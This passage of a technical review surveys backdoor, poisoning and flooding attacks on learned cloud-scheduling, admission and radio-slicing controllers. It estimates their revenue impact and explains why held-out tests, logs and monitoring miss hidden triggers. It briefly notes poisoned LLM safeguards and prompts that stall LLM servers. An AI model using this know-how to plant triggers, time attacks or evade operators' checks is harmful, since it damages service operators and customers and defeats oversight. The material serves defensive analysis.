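The trigger is a set of rules about how consecutive values differ. In the scheduling test, these values appear to be job lengths. One of the four triggers that Yu and colleagues tested is a run of four jobs in which the first two are almost equally long, the third is much longer, and the fourth is slightly shorter than the third. Lengths of roughly 157, 154, 249 and 231 million instructions would match it. Each of these lengths would occur occasionally in the simulated traffic, where lengths vary around 200 with a standard deviation of 20, but the complete pattern would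 appear by chance less than once in a million jobs.

The scheduler's LSTM layers carry information about earlier jobs from each decision to the next. Learners of this type usually train on past experiences drawn in random order. Yu and colleagues instead drew runs of consecutive experiences, which kept the pattern intact. Because LSTM memory is limited, they restricted both the trigger and its effect to at most ten decisions in the main tests.

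When the last job of a trigger arrives during training, the attacker replaces the reward r with 1 − r for a set number of decisions. A job that starts immediately on a suitable machine then earns 0, and one that waits 0.3 seconds earns 0.75. The model learns to schedule badly for that many decisions and then return to normal. Unlike TrojDRL, the attack has no target action, so the attacker trains the model to choose poorly without specifying which machine it should choose.

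The effect lasted between three and seven decisions, depending on the trigger. At 20 jobs a second, seven decisions take about a third of a second. By a rough calculation, if the model sent seven average jobs, evenly spaced, to one idle and suitable machine, the seventh would wait 0.3 seconds and so take four times as long as it should.

Yu and colleagues tested every trigger at five arrival rates, from 10 to 30 jobs a second. Clean performance, measured as the backdoored model's reward divided by that of a normally trained model, ranged from 96% to 99%. Attack success ranged from 91% to 100%. The abstract gives averages of 97.8% for clean performance and 97.5% for attack success, but the detailed results average about 97.5% and 97.8% respectively, a negligible difference.

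The lowest attack success rate was 91%, for a trigger with an if-then-else rule at 10 jobs a second. The same trigger reached 99% at 30 jobs a second. Yu and colleagues suggest that heavier traffic makes harmful actions easier for the model to find, which would explain the difference. Training on this trigger also converged more slowly, and a larger network helped.

In these results, an attack counts as successful if performance got worse by any amount after the trigger. A success rate of 97.8% therefore shows that the trigger reliably did some harm, but not how much. Yu and colleagues present response times only in charts, which show that the times rose after each trigger and quickly returned to normal once the set duration ended. When two triggers came close together, the second did more harm because jobs delayed by the first were still in the queues.

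The simulated cloud also had ample spare capacity. At 30 jobs a second and 0.1 seconds per job, good scheduling would keep only about three of the ten machines busy on average. In an additional test at 55 jobs a second, it would keep five or six busy. The experiment therefore barely tested the scarcity that makes admission control necessary, although Yu and colleagues found that heavier load made the attack more harmful. They also wanted the backdoor to survive common defences but did not test it against any.

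### A radio controller that starves one slice

In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) attacked a controller that decides how much radio capacity each network slice receives. Their test framework, MalO-RAN, trains backdoored controllers and installs them as xApps, which are downloadable control programs. The attacker is a vendor who trains an xApp and offers it in a marketplace, much as in *ORAN-DEFEND*.

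The training data came from Colosseum, a large testbed in which real radios exchange signals while hardware between them imitates distance and obstacles. The dataset covers 73 hours of operation at seven base stations with 42 users. Each base station divides 50 blocks of radio capacity among three slices. One slice carries broadband traffic at 4 megabits per second for each user, and the other two carry small amounts of machine data and urgent messages. The controller chooses from 21 allocations, which give a slice between 3 and 42 blocks. Its reward is the sum of each slice's ratio of blocks allocated to blocks requested.

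Lacava and colleagues present the attack as a way to favour some tenants over others, for example by harming a competitor's subscribers. They tested only the harm. When the trigger appears, the controller is meant to cut the broadband slice to 3 blocks, the smallest allocation available. Broadband users need the most capacity, so such a cut would harm them most.

The trigger consists of false measurements that reach the controller. In one version, the base station reports 19 connected users and a power headroom (a measure of how much more transmission power a phone has available) of 15. Both values are within the normal range, but neither occurs in the dataset, where the headroom is always 0 or 31. The other version uses negative values for queued data, throughput and packet count. These are impossible, so a simple range check would catch them.

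Attack success was nearly the same for both versions, so knowing which values look plausible did not help the attacker plant the backdoor. That knowledge might still help hide the trigger from the operator. Neither version of the trigger ever occurs in the honest data, unlike the odd pairing of memory size and job length discussed in the previous section, and this makes the attacker's task easier.

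The TrojDRL attack, which uses fixed false rewards, produced the target allocation on fewer than 1% of triggered inputs in every configuration. The SleeperNets attack, which adjusts the false reward to the situation, succeeded on 90–92% of triggered inputs when the attacker poisoned 1% or 10% of the observations, but on only about 3% when the attacker poisoned 0.5%.

Lacava and colleagues argue that fixed rewards cannot adapt to different network states, the same weakness that appeared in the two-slot cluster. But their comparison is flawed because the largest reward offset tested was 0.5, and SleeperNets generally changed the rewards by more than TrojDRL did. A larger fixed bonus might have worked better, so these results do not rule out TrojDRL as a threat to such controllers.

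More surprisingly, SleeperNets also failed when the attacker poisoned 25% of the observations, with success rates of 1–2%. Lacava and colleagues suggest that the model may treat the altered measurements as irrelevant because they no longer fit the rewards, or that the false rewards may dominate training so much that the model always chooses the target allocation of 3 blocks, at which point the attack stops forcing actions. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the figures, because a model that always chose 3 blocks would also choose them whenever the trigger appeared, and the attack's success rate would be close to 100%.

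A vendor who controls the training can try several poisoning rates and sell only a model that works, but the narrow range of effective rates would be a serious obstacle for someone with only one chance to poison an operator's log. Lacava and colleagues did not test this weaker attacker. They consider it less likely in Open RAN, where the rules require operators to train models on recorded data before using them in the network. The radio experiment uses a fixed dataset, but its attacker also controls the training, so it does not test the suggestion by Rathbun and colleagues that such datasets make an attack easier.

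For the live test, Lacava and colleagues installed a controller poisoned with SleeperNets in a working Open RAN system on Colosseum. A single device in the broadband slice downloaded data. The controller gave the slice about 30 blocks until the trigger appeared, about 21 seconds into the test, when the allocation fell to 3. The device's throughput fell by 87% on average. The allocation sometimes jumped back up because about one in eleven triggered inputs did not produce the target action.

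The amount of data queued for the device fell by half, although the connection had become much slower. The sender used TCP, a protocol that sends data more slowly when the network cannot keep up, so less data reached the queue. An operator watching only for growing queues would have seen an apparent improvement.

In their abstract, Lacava and colleagues report an 87% degradation in network performance, but the figure comes from one device. They did not measure revenue, and the test does not show what a favoured tenant would gain from the freed capacity. The test does show that the trigger works in running network software. Because they did not compare the poisoned controller with one trained on clean data, the experiment does not show that the backdoored controller would appear normal when the trigger is absent.

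### Backdoors that spread between edge servers

An operator with many edge sites may train one model using data from all of them. A common method is federated learning, in which each site trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and returns the updated model to every site. The raw data stays local, but each site has some influence over the model that all the others use.

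In *Stability-Based Analysis and Defense against Backdoor Attacks on Edge Computing Services*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on services that learn collaboratively. These services include applications that run on edge servers and models that manage the servers themselves. The paper's examples of management are caching and communication, not admission control. In the simulations, once one or more servers carried out a backdoor attack, the hidden behaviour spread rapidly to all the relevant servers.

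Combining the changes from many sites can dilute a backdoor, but honest sites have no examples of the correct response to the trigger. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, by Yang, Zheng and colleagues, describes the same spread as the problem its defence is meant to solve. The paper takes this spread as its starting point, so it does not independently confirm it.

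Zhao and colleagues propose a defence based on stability. In learning theory, a training method is stable if changing a few examples changes the trained model only slightly, so a few poisoned examples would have little influence. A stable method would also learn less from rare but genuine examples, such as a type of job that customers submit only at the end of the year. That would explain the trade-off that Zhao and colleagues analyse between a service's expected performance and its resistance to backdoors.

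In the experiments, the defence worked against attacks of different strengths and did not require the operator to know whether an attacker was present, which operators seldom know. For an admission model trained across many sites, it is not yet known how much revenue the added stability would cost. If the model learned too little from rare but high-paying requests, the operator would lose money every day, even if no attack ever came.

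### How the experiments compare

The experiments measure different things, so their success rates do not form a ranking.

| | Yu and colleagues | Lacava and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which of ten machines runs a job | How many radio blocks a slice receives | Decisions of edge services that learn collaboratively |
| Trigger | Pattern in the lengths of four to six consecutive jobs | False values in two or three network measurements | Pattern in the input to the shared model |
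| Attacker's access | Controls training, then needs only to submit jobs | Controls training, then must falsify measurements | Controls one or more participating servers |
| Clean performance | 96–99% of a normal model's reward | No comparison with a clean model | Weighed against resistance to backdoors |
| Attack success | Performance fell after 91–100% of triggers | Target allocation on up to 92% of triggered inputs with SleeperNets, under 1% with TrojDRL | Backdoor spread to all relevant servers |
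| Service quality or revenue | Response time, no revenue | Throughput and queued data for one device, no revenue | Expected performance of the service |

### From scheduling and slicing to accept-or-refuse

Admission and resource allocation are closely related tasks. *Digital Twin Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Admission Control* (2023) notes that some researchers treat slice admission as a form of resource allocation that handles one request at a time. The models can also have similar inputs. The admission model in *Tenant-Aware Slice Admission Control using Neural Networks-Based Policy Agent* (Batista et al., 2019) takes in the system's utilisation, the amount of each resource requested, and the slice's duration, priority and tenant.

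A tenant chooses the requested resources and the duration, so those fields could carry a trigger. An attacker could also use the tenant field to have a competitor's requests refused. The trigger would combine the competitor's identity with a second condition, so that the model refuses only some of those requests. No one has tested this on an admission model.

The utilisation figure in Batista et al.'s model reflects past admissions but would not preserve the exact order and size of the last four requests, so the scheduler attack would need a different trigger for such a model.

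Yu and colleagues replace the reward r with 1 − r, which would teach an admission model to refuse every job for the set number of requests, even in an empty cluster. In the cluster with premium jobs at $100 and economy jobs at $30, the prices can be scaled to rewards of 1 and 0.3, with 0 for a refusal. The change then gives 0 for accepting a premium job, 0.7 for accepting an economy job and 1 for refusing either. Refusing also keeps the slot free for later.

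Batista et al. count a refusal as a loss of revenue, which would make the changed reward for refusing even higher. But if the reward also includes penalties for poor service, accepting a job when the cluster is overloaded may bring a negative reward, such as −0.5, which would be changed to 1.5. This is more than the changed reward of 1 for refusing, so the model would learn to accept jobs that it cannot serve properly and refuse those that it can.

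A customer could not rely on this method in either case to get a particular job accepted while the cluster is merely busy. That would require a reward tied to a target decision, as in TrojDRL or SleeperNets. The attacker would also have little control over who is harmed, because the method affects whichever requests arrive next.

In the simulation, Yu and colleagues changed the job sequence directly, so no other customer's jobs could interrupt the trigger. In a real service that receives 20 other jobs per second, an attacker would have to submit all four trigger jobs within about 35 milliseconds to have an even chance of avoiding an interruption.

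Some mistakes also last longer than others. A radio controller keeps revising its allocation, so the attacker must maintain the trigger, and the victim briefly regains capacity each time the attack fails. An accepted job may keep its slot for hours after the trigger has gone, so an attacker who wants a job accepted may need only one success and does not need a 90% success rate per attempt. A wrongly refused customer can ask again, and the second request may not contain the trigger.

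These success rates do not transfer to admission control. A radio controller with 21 possible allocations would rarely choose the smallest one for its busiest slice without a backdoor. In the TrojDRL results, controllers that had failed to learn the backdoor chose that allocation less than 1% of the time, so a success rate of 90% is almost entirely due to the backdoor. An admission model has only two options, so it would choose the attacker's target more often even without a backdoor.

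An attacker might also need less poisoning to backdoor an admission model, because it has only two options. Lacava and colleagues suspect that the large number of possible allocations made their attack harder than those in the original SleeperNets tests, although they did not vary the number to check.

The attacker's control over the inputs may be the hardest condition to reproduce. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) points out that most experiments on backdoored reinforcement learning let the attacker control everything the model observes, whereas a real attacker can change only part of it. A cloud customer's backdoor would have to produce the target decision under every load the customer might encounter, including when the cluster is nearly full and a clean model is most likely to refuse.

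## What a backdoor does to capacity, service quality and revenue

The harm from a backdoored admission model depends on what the attacker uses it for. No published experiment has measured it, but a standard queueing formula gives an estimate for a small cluster, and attacks that need no backdoor show how admission controllers react to manipulation.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker may be a customer who only wants their jobs accepted at a low price during a busy hour. This attacker does not want to bring the service down, because their jobs run on it.

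Another attacker may want the system to refuse a rival's customers. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) explains that in mobile networks, software called an xApp can change a slice's admission policy while the network is running and allow or block new connections on that slice. A backdoored xApp could block new connections on a competitor's slice when the trigger appears.

The closest experiment on targeted refusal concerns language models. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks on safeguards, which are filters that block harmful requests. The attacker made the safeguard reject a client's harmless requests by inserting a short piece of text into that client's prompt template or by poisoning the model's fine-tuning. The experiment supports the idea that an attacker can cause a chosen victim's requests to be refused, but it does not show how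 such an attack would work under changing load, because a safeguard filters requests by content, regardless of free capacity.

A saboteur may want to overload the service or leave it idle. To overload it, the saboteur needs the model to accept more work than the hardware can handle. This is impossible if each job needs a whole slot, because a full cluster has nowhere to put another job even if the model accepts it. But jobs can share memory, processor time and radio capacity, and one job too many can slow down all the others. A saboteur who wants the service idle needs the model to refuse paying customers while slots are empty.

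In all these cases, the attacker can choose when to activate the backdoor. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) studies a backdoored reinforcement-learning model whose opponent knows the trigger. The opponent uses a second network to decide when to start the trigger. It aims for the largest gain while spending as little time as possible on trigger actions, to avoid detection. An attacker on an admission model would have a similar reason to wait, because a wrong decision harms the operator far more at some loads than at others.

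### Ten slots and the Erlang formula

Suppose, for example, that a cluster has ten slots and no queue, and that jobs last an hour on average. Premium requests arrive at random times, averaging six an hour, and each pays $5 if the operator accepts it. Basic jobs pay $1 each. Without a backdoor, the admission policy refuses all basic jobs and accepts every premium job that fits.

The Erlang loss formula, which telephone engineers developed to decide how many lines an exchange needs, gives the blocking probability of such a system:

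B = (A^C / C!) / Σ (A^k / k!), with k running from 0 to C

C is the number of slots, and A is the offered load, the number of acceptable requests per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. Each term A^k/k! is proportional to the share of time that exactly k slots are busy, so the fraction is the share of time that all C are busy. If requests arrive at random, the same fraction of them find the cluster full.

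With C = 10 slots and an offered load of A = 6, the blocking probability B is 4.3%. The operator accepts 95.7% of the premium requests and earns 6 × $5 × 0.957, or about $28.71 an hour. On average, 5.7 of the ten slots are busy.

Suppose that nine slots are busy and a trigger gets a basic job into the last one. A premium customer who arrives before any job finishes will find the cluster full and leave. Even if a job finishes in time, the cluster has one fewer free slot than it should, and a later customer may be turned away instead. Once the basic job has displaced one premium customer, the cluster holds as many jobs as it would have held without the basic job, so there is no further damage. This assumes that job lengths follow the exponential distribution, the usual choice in such models, under which a job that has run for an hour is no closer to finishing than a new one.

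The expected cost of a wrong acceptance is therefore $5 times the chance that the job displaces a premium customer. In this system, that chance equals the blocking probability of the whole cluster divided by the blocking probability of a smaller cluster with only as many slots as are now busy. The chance is 57% when nine slots are busy (an expected cost of $2.87), 23% when seven are ($1.17), 16% when six are ($0.81), and 4% when the cluster is empty ($0.22).

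To keep the calculation to one formula, the example assumes that every basic job should be refused. On these figures, though, an operator who wanted the most revenue would accept a $1 basic job while about six or fewer slots were busy. Some of the acceptances that the example treats as wrong therefore earn money.

The table gives the hourly results when the attacker's requests arrive at random times.

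| What the model does | Offered load | Premium requests that find no slot | Revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 6 | 4.3% | $28.71 |
| Accepts one triggered basic job an hour | 7 | 7.9% | $28.56 |
| Accepts three triggered basic jobs an hour | 9 | 16.8% | $27.46 |
| Accepts one triggered basic job an hour, lasting three hours | 9 | 16.8% | $25.79 |
| Refuses one premium request in six | 5 | 1.8% of the rest | $24.54 |

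Premium customers bear most of the harm. One triggered job an hour nearly doubles the share of them who find no slot, but revenue falls by only 15 cents, or half a percent, because the attacker's jobs bring in 92 cents against the $1.07 lost in premium income. Many of the attacker's jobs also arrive when the cluster has plenty of room, so they displace nobody.

With three triggered jobs an hour, the cluster is full more often, and each extra job is more likely to displace another. For every basic job accepted, the operator loses an average of 0.30 premium jobs, up from 0.23. Premium income falls by $3.74 and the basic jobs bring in $2.50, leaving the operator $1.25 worse off.

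Longer jobs do more damage for the same number of triggers. The formula depends on the average length of a job, not on how the lengths vary, so one three-hour job an hour fills the cluster as much as three one-hour jobs. If the operator charges by the job, the attacker pays $1 instead of $3 for the same capacity, and revenue falls by $2.92. If the operator charges by the hour, the result is the same as for three short jobs. In the simulations by Sulaiman and colleagues, described earlier, the policy benefited most from refusing slices that would have stayed for a long time, and a backdoor that let such slices in would remove that benefit.

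The operator's loss also depends on when the attacker sends the trigger. An attacker who sends it only when nine slots are busy costs the operator $1.87 per job after the $1 fee, compared with about 16 cents for one who sends a job an hour at random. Customers cannot normally see how many slots are busy, but they can guess from the time of day or from how often the service refuses their ordinary requests.

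Wrong refusals are much more expensive here. If the model turns away one premium request in six, the operator loses $4.17 an hour, nearly 30 times the loss from one triggered basic job an hour. The refused customer would probably have found a slot, so each refusal costs the operator $4.78 on average. The other five customers in six get better service than before the attack, because the slot stays open and their chance of finding the cluster full falls from 4.3% to 1.8%. This recovers 62 cents of the operator's loss.

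A trigger that made the model refuse everyone for an hour would cost the operator nearly all of the $28.71. By the end of the hour, the average number of busy slots would fall from 5.7 to about 2.1. The operator would recover a little of the loss afterwards, because it would refuse fewer people while the cluster was emptier.

The example leaves out retries, queues and daily peaks. Retries would reduce the loss from wrong refusals. Daily peaks would increase the loss from wrong acceptances, since more of those acceptances would occur when slots are scarce.

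### When the loss breaks a contract

A service-level agreement can turn a small loss into a large one. Suppose the operator promises to refund 10% of premium fees if it refuses more than 6% of premium requests in a month. Under the healthy policy, it refuses 4.3% and owes nothing. With one triggered basic job an hour, it refuses 7.9% and must refund $2.76 for every hour of the month. This raises the cost of the attack from 15 cents to $2.91 an hour. Slightly more than one triggered job every two hours would be enough to exceed the 6% limit.

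The credits an operator owes for wrong refusals depend on whether the contract measures the refusal rate across all premium customers or for each one separately. If the rate is averaged across all of them, it is 18%, and the operator owes every premium customer a credit, including those whose service improved. If it is measured separately and the backdoor causes refusals for just one customer, only that customer has a claim. A customer who pays by the job and has every job refused has paid no fees, so a 10% credit is worth nothing to them.

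Many service agreements count failures over a moving window, so a single wrong decision can affect compliance until it leaves the window. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, a slice meets its agreement if its average data rate was high enough and the operator served a minimum share of its requests over the last 20 time slots. The minimum share is 85% for broadband, 95% for urgent messages and 80% for machine data. The controller's reward is the total weight of the requests it serves, minus 2 for each slice in breach in each slot.

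The urgent slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots. One failure lowers the share served to about 88%, below the required 95%, and stays in the window for 20 slots. Serving the request earns a reward of 0.4, while failing to serve it can bring up to 40 in penalties. A backdoor that refused one urgent request every 20 slots could keep the slice in breach.

The jammer in that study could disrupt only five of the network's eleven blocks of radio capacity at a time. Broadband needed five blocks, whereas urgent messages and machine data together needed four, so the jammer mostly attacked those two and left broadband almost unharmed. Broadband also recovered fastest after the attack. A backdoor would have no such limit, so the attacker could choose the slice with the strictest service guarantee or the largest penalty.

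Penalties also determine how cautious a healthy policy should be. Sharma, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?*, studied admission on Starlink satellite links, where capacity changes from second to second. Their controller predicts link capacity and admits one session for every 10 megabits per second. It breaks promises to customers when it predicts too much capacity and leaves capacity unsold when it predicts too little. On recorded data from three links, cautious predictions raised availability from about 93.4% to 99.2%.

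At Sharma and colleagues' illustrative prices, the aggressive policy was still cheaper. On the Chicago link, it cost 0.473 an hour in credits and lost sales, against 0.629 for the cautious one. The cautious policy became cheaper only when an hour of broken service cost more than about four times what an hour of sold service brought in (3.87 to 4.05 times across the three links). Sharma and colleagues conclude that consumer broadband falls below this threshold, while business contracts with credits of 10–25% of the monthly fee are well above it.

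The same prices would affect which backdoor does more damage. A consumer service with small credits loses mainly from wrong refusals, because they leave capacity unsold. A business service may lose more from wrong acceptances if they make it fail existing customers. Sharma and colleagues make penalties proportional to the hours of broken service, but note that real credits rise in steps up to a maximum. An attacker could do the most harm for the least effort by pushing the service just past a step. Beyond the maximum, further failures add nothing to the credits the operator owes, though customers may leave.

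### Bursts that shut an admission controller

Attackers can make an admission controller refuse good requests without ever touching its training. In 2005, Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues, in *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems*, attacked a controller that admits a share of incoming requests and adjusts that share to the server's load. The controller follows a written rule and learns nothing:

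new share = old share + K × (target load − current load)

The parameter K sets how strongly the controller reacts. The attacker sends a short burst of requests that pushes the server into thrashing, a state in which it spends much of its time moving data between memory and disk. This slows the server, so the overload lasts well beyond the burst. While it lasts, the controller keeps lowering the share of requests it admits and turns legitimate customers away. Once the server recovers, the attacker sends another burst.

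Guirguis and colleagues define the attack's potency as the number of legitimate requests refused for each request the attacker sends. In their mathematical model, 100 legitimate requests arrived per unit of time, and the attacker sent a burst of requests every 50 units. The controller normally admitted 87.5% of requests, but this fell below 60% after a burst, and the potency was over 100.

The printed settings are inconsistent with this result. With K at 0.01 and a target load of 70%, the admitted share can fall by at most 0.3 percentage points per unit of time, or 15 points between two bursts, so it could not drop from 87.5% to below 60% in that time. One of the settings is probably a misprint, and the laboratory results are better evidence.

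In the laboratory, four machines sent requests to a Linux web server with the same kind of controller, which measured load by memory use. A burst of 800 requests caused more than 200 seconds of thrashing, and the controller took over six minutes to admit everyone again. The potency was 8, so legitimate customers lost about 6,400 requests per burst. When the controller received its load measurements about 60 seconds late, the potency rose above 18, because the controller kept admitting requests long after the server was overloaded. Guirguis and colleagues regard their laboratory figures as lower bounds, because Linux ends some tasks when thrashing becomes severe and they had to keep the load below that point.

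A larger K reduced the damage but would make the controller overreact to ordinary changes in demand. Capping how many requests run at once also helps, but may leave the server underused when requests are small. Queueing excess requests replaces refusals with delays, which may be just as bad for an online auction or a game.

A later paper, *Adversarial exploits of end-systems adaptation dynamics* (Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues, 2007), extended the attack to load balancers, which spread requests over several servers. According to the paper, an ordinary flood requires many hijacked computers and the victim notices it at once, whereas short bursts need fewer resources and cause swings in load that also occur in normal operation.

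A backdoor that admits one job has low potency. In the ten-slot cluster, a triggered request displaces about 0.2 premium jobs if it arrives at a random time and 0.57 if it takes the last slot, compared with 8 in the web-server experiment. But the backdoor lets the attacker control who gains and who loses, whereas the burst attack harms whoever arrives next and works only if the server slows down under overload.

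The two methods could also reinforce each other. In the web-server experiment, the controller admitted fewer requests until the server recovered. A model with an "accept" backdoor would keep admitting triggered requests during that time, so the attacker could keep the server overloaded. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

Services that run large language models have a similar weakness. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attacker who sends requests that produce very long answers. These fill the memory where the server keeps intermediate results for each conversation, until they trigger the scheduler's admission control. *ThinkTrap* describes prompts that make a model generate text for a very long time or endlessly. Sent at well under ten requests a minute, a common limit for such services, these prompts reduced throughput to as little as 1% of normal. Limiting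 the number of requests therefore gives little protection when one accepted request can take up so much capacity, and the same would be true of requests that a backdoor let in.

### Fake requests for network slices

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Flooding Attacks on 5G Radio Access Network Slicing* (Shi and Sagduyu, 2021) simulated an attack on a learned controller that decides which requests for radio capacity to serve, whereas the burst attack worked on a written rule. The controller is one of the closest matches to an admission model, although it keeps unserved requests on a waiting list until their deadline instead of refusing them at once.

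A base station has 11 blocks of capacity. Three users and the attacker each send a request an average of once every two time slots, so a quarter of all requests are fake. Each request has a priority weight from 1 to 5, which the controller earns if it serves the request. The attacker always claims a weight of 5 and uses Q-learning to learn how many blocks to ask for. Small requests are easy to serve but leave room for others, while large ones may not fit.

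Without the attack, the controller earned a reward of 1,783 over the last 1,000 slots of the simulation. With it, the total rose to 2,593, but only 523 came from real users. The controller served 85% of the fake requests, measured by weight, and 11% of the real ones, down from roughly 39% without the attack. The reward from real users was 614 under a simpler attack in which every fake request was for one block, and 1,630 under one in which the fake requests were for random amounts.

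The total reward rose by 45% because the controller counts fake requests as successes. In this simulation, the weights represent priority, not payments. In a cloud that bills for every accepted job, the extra reward would be income unless the attacker used stolen accounts or never paid, but real customers would not benefit.

The attack also worked against controllers that were not learned. When the base station served requests in order of arrival, the reward from real users fell from 1,416 to 429, a drop of 70%, compared with 71% under the learned controller. A rule that took the best available request at each moment earned more under attack than the learned controller did, 653 against 523. Shi and Sagduyu explain that the learned controller had learned to hold back capacity for valuable requests, which were now mostly fake.

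Sending fewer fake requests weakened the attack. When the attacker sent one every ten slots instead of one every two, real users kept 1,587 of the original 1,783. The attack was also weaker when more real users were competing. They kept 54% of their normal reward when there were 50 of them, compared with 29% when there were three.

An operator might notice a user who always claims the highest priority, so Shi and Sagduyu tested disguised versions of the attack. With weights drawn evenly from 1 to 5, the attack left real users with 1,161, more than twice as much as the undisguised attack did. Another version, which varied the weights with the amount of free capacity but still used each weight about equally often overall, left them with 1,008.

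A backdoor would remove this trade-off between the strength of an attack and how well it is hidden. A request carrying the trigger could be admitted even at the lowest priority and price. The attacker might also need far fewer requests against a cloud service, where jobs can last for hours. In the simulation, a served request held its blocks for at most ten slots, or 2.3 milliseconds, so the attacker had to keep sending new requests.

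### Heavy work on weak machines

A wrong decision about where a job should run can also reduce capacity. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks in Fog Computing Resource Provisioning Through Proactive Hardening*, simulated an attack on fog computing, where small servers near users do work that would otherwise go to a distant data centre. A dispatcher groups requests by the computing, storage access and data transfer they need and by the delay and errors they can tolerate. It matches each group to a virtual machine of suitable strength and assigns each new request to the most similar group.

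The attacker first sends fake requests to find the boundaries between groups, then slightly alters some genuine requests so that demanding work goes to a group served by a weaker machine. When the dispatcher next recalculates its groups from past requests, it includes the altered ones, which also shifts the boundaries. The attack misleads a clean model and then poisons it, but it uses no trigger.

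Under attack, the share of tasks that missed their deadline or exceeded their permitted error rate rose from 6% to 38%, while utilisation rose from about 71% to 100%. Without an attack, the dispatcher could reach 90% utilisation only with settings under which 45% of tasks failed, so high utilisation did not indicate good service in either case.

Salmi and Bogucka then trained the dispatcher to keep slightly altered requests in their original groups. Failures fell back to 6%, and utilisation returned to about 98% of its original level. They note that the simulated requests were spread evenly and the groups lay close together, so a small change was enough to move a request across a boundary. Real workloads with clearer groups might be harder to attack this way.

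An attacker with a backdoor would not need to find boundaries or stay near them. The trigger could cause a request anywhere in the normal range to be sent to the wrong machine or wrongly admitted. Training on small alterations might weaken a trigger that consists of a tiny change, because it teaches a model to ignore small differences between requests. It would probably do little against a trigger that combines ordinary values in an unusual way, because a request with that combination may not be close to any that the model treats correctly.

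## Why ordinary tests and monitoring miss the backdoor

Before an operator deploys an admission model, someone normally tests it on past requests. Staff then monitor revenue and refusals. These checks can catch a model that decides badly in general, but a backdoored model decides well on nearly every request.

### Held-out requests

Testers usually hold back part of the log, train the model on the rest, and compare its decisions on the held-out part with the recorded ones. Suppose the trigger is the odd pairing of memory size and job length described earlier, which appears by chance once in 3,072 requests. A test on 10,000 requests would contain it about three times. If the model got all three wrong, its measured accuracy would fall by 0.03 percentage points. If the trigger also required a particular value in a third field with 16 possible values, the test would have an 82% chance of not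 containing it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem at a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but spot-checks miss wrong decisions on rare inputs. The firm could then sell applicants a way to guarantee approval by changing the last few bits of the amount they request.

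If the attacker poisoned the log itself, a test on held-out entries can miss the backdoor even when some of those entries contain the trigger. If 100 of a log's 100,000 entries are poisoned, a random tenth held out for testing will include about ten of them, each labelled with the attacker's target decision. The backdoored model's decisions match those labels, so the test counts about ten wrong decisions as correct and would give a clean model a slightly lower score.

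Random sampling also breaks up any trigger made of a sequence, such as the four-job pattern that Yu and colleagues used against a cloud scheduler. A simulator test keeps the order of requests, but that pattern would almost never appear by chance during the test.

### What a refusal leaves in the log

The log has no outcomes for the jobs that the operator refused. Researchers call this selective labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of lending, where a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions, the main example in a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court.

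Operators lose less information about refused cases in admission control than in lending, because a request often states its price and size. An operator can store these for refused jobs too, as Shen and colleagues do, and can then see from the log that, for example, the model refused a $5 job while four slots were free. But the log can't include how long the job would have run or what penalties it would have caused, which the operator may need to know to prove that the refusal was wrong.

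Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcomes of refused cases from similar cases that were accepted. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records contain everything relevant. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains single estimates rather than ranges by assuming that the recorded features explain who was accepted, apart from chance, and that every kind of case has some chance of acceptance. An operator can meet the first assumption by logging all of the model's inputs, but a "refuse" backdoor violates the second because the model refuses every triggered request, leaving no accepted ones for comparison.

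Figures based only on accepted cases can even improve while the harm grows. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that a policy optimised to reduce the disparity between groups among the people it accepts can mask the true disparity. In the ten-slot cluster from the previous section, refusing one premium customer in six gave the other five better service.

A model that keeps learning in service may still not correct a wrong refusal. *Learning a Discrete Set of Optimal Allocation Rules in a Queueing System* (Adler, Moharrami and Subramanian, 2022) studies a service with identical servers and no queue. Each accepted job pays a fixed reward R and costs c per hour to run. Jobs last 1/μ hours on average, so accepting one earns R − c/μ on average. The best policy accepts every job that finds a free server when μ is above c/R, and refuses all jobs when μ is below it.

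The dispatcher in this system has to estimate μ from the arrival times and the number of busy servers. If an early estimate is too low, the dispatcher refuses everyone, the servers empty, and it gets no more evidence about μ. Adler and colleagues prevent this by having the dispatcher sometimes accept jobs it would refuse under the current estimate, with a probability that shrinks over time. *Learning-based Optimal Admission Control in a Single Server Queuing System* (2022) uses exploration phases in which every customer joins the queue.

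Forced acceptances, in which the operator overrules the model's refusal, would provide little evidence of a backdoor. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, the model refuses a fifth of them, and the operator overrules one refusal in a hundred. If 33 requests a day contain the trigger and the model refuses them all, about one triggered request would be accepted every three days, among some 600 overruled refusals, and it would run and pay like any other good job.

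A wrong acceptance is fully logged, but the entry looks harmless because the triggered job runs normally and its fee is paid. When that job takes the capacity a premium customer needs, refusing the customer is correct at that moment, and nothing in the log connects the refusal to the earlier acceptance.

### Odd decisions that may be right

An engineer who finds a suspicious decision still has to show that it was wrong. Refusing a job while servers are idle can be correct, because the job may cost more to run than it pays. In the system that Adler and colleagues studied, a job that pays $5 and costs $4 an hour to run is worth accepting only if jobs last less than 75 minutes on average. If the average is longer, the best policy is to refuse every job, even when all the servers are free.

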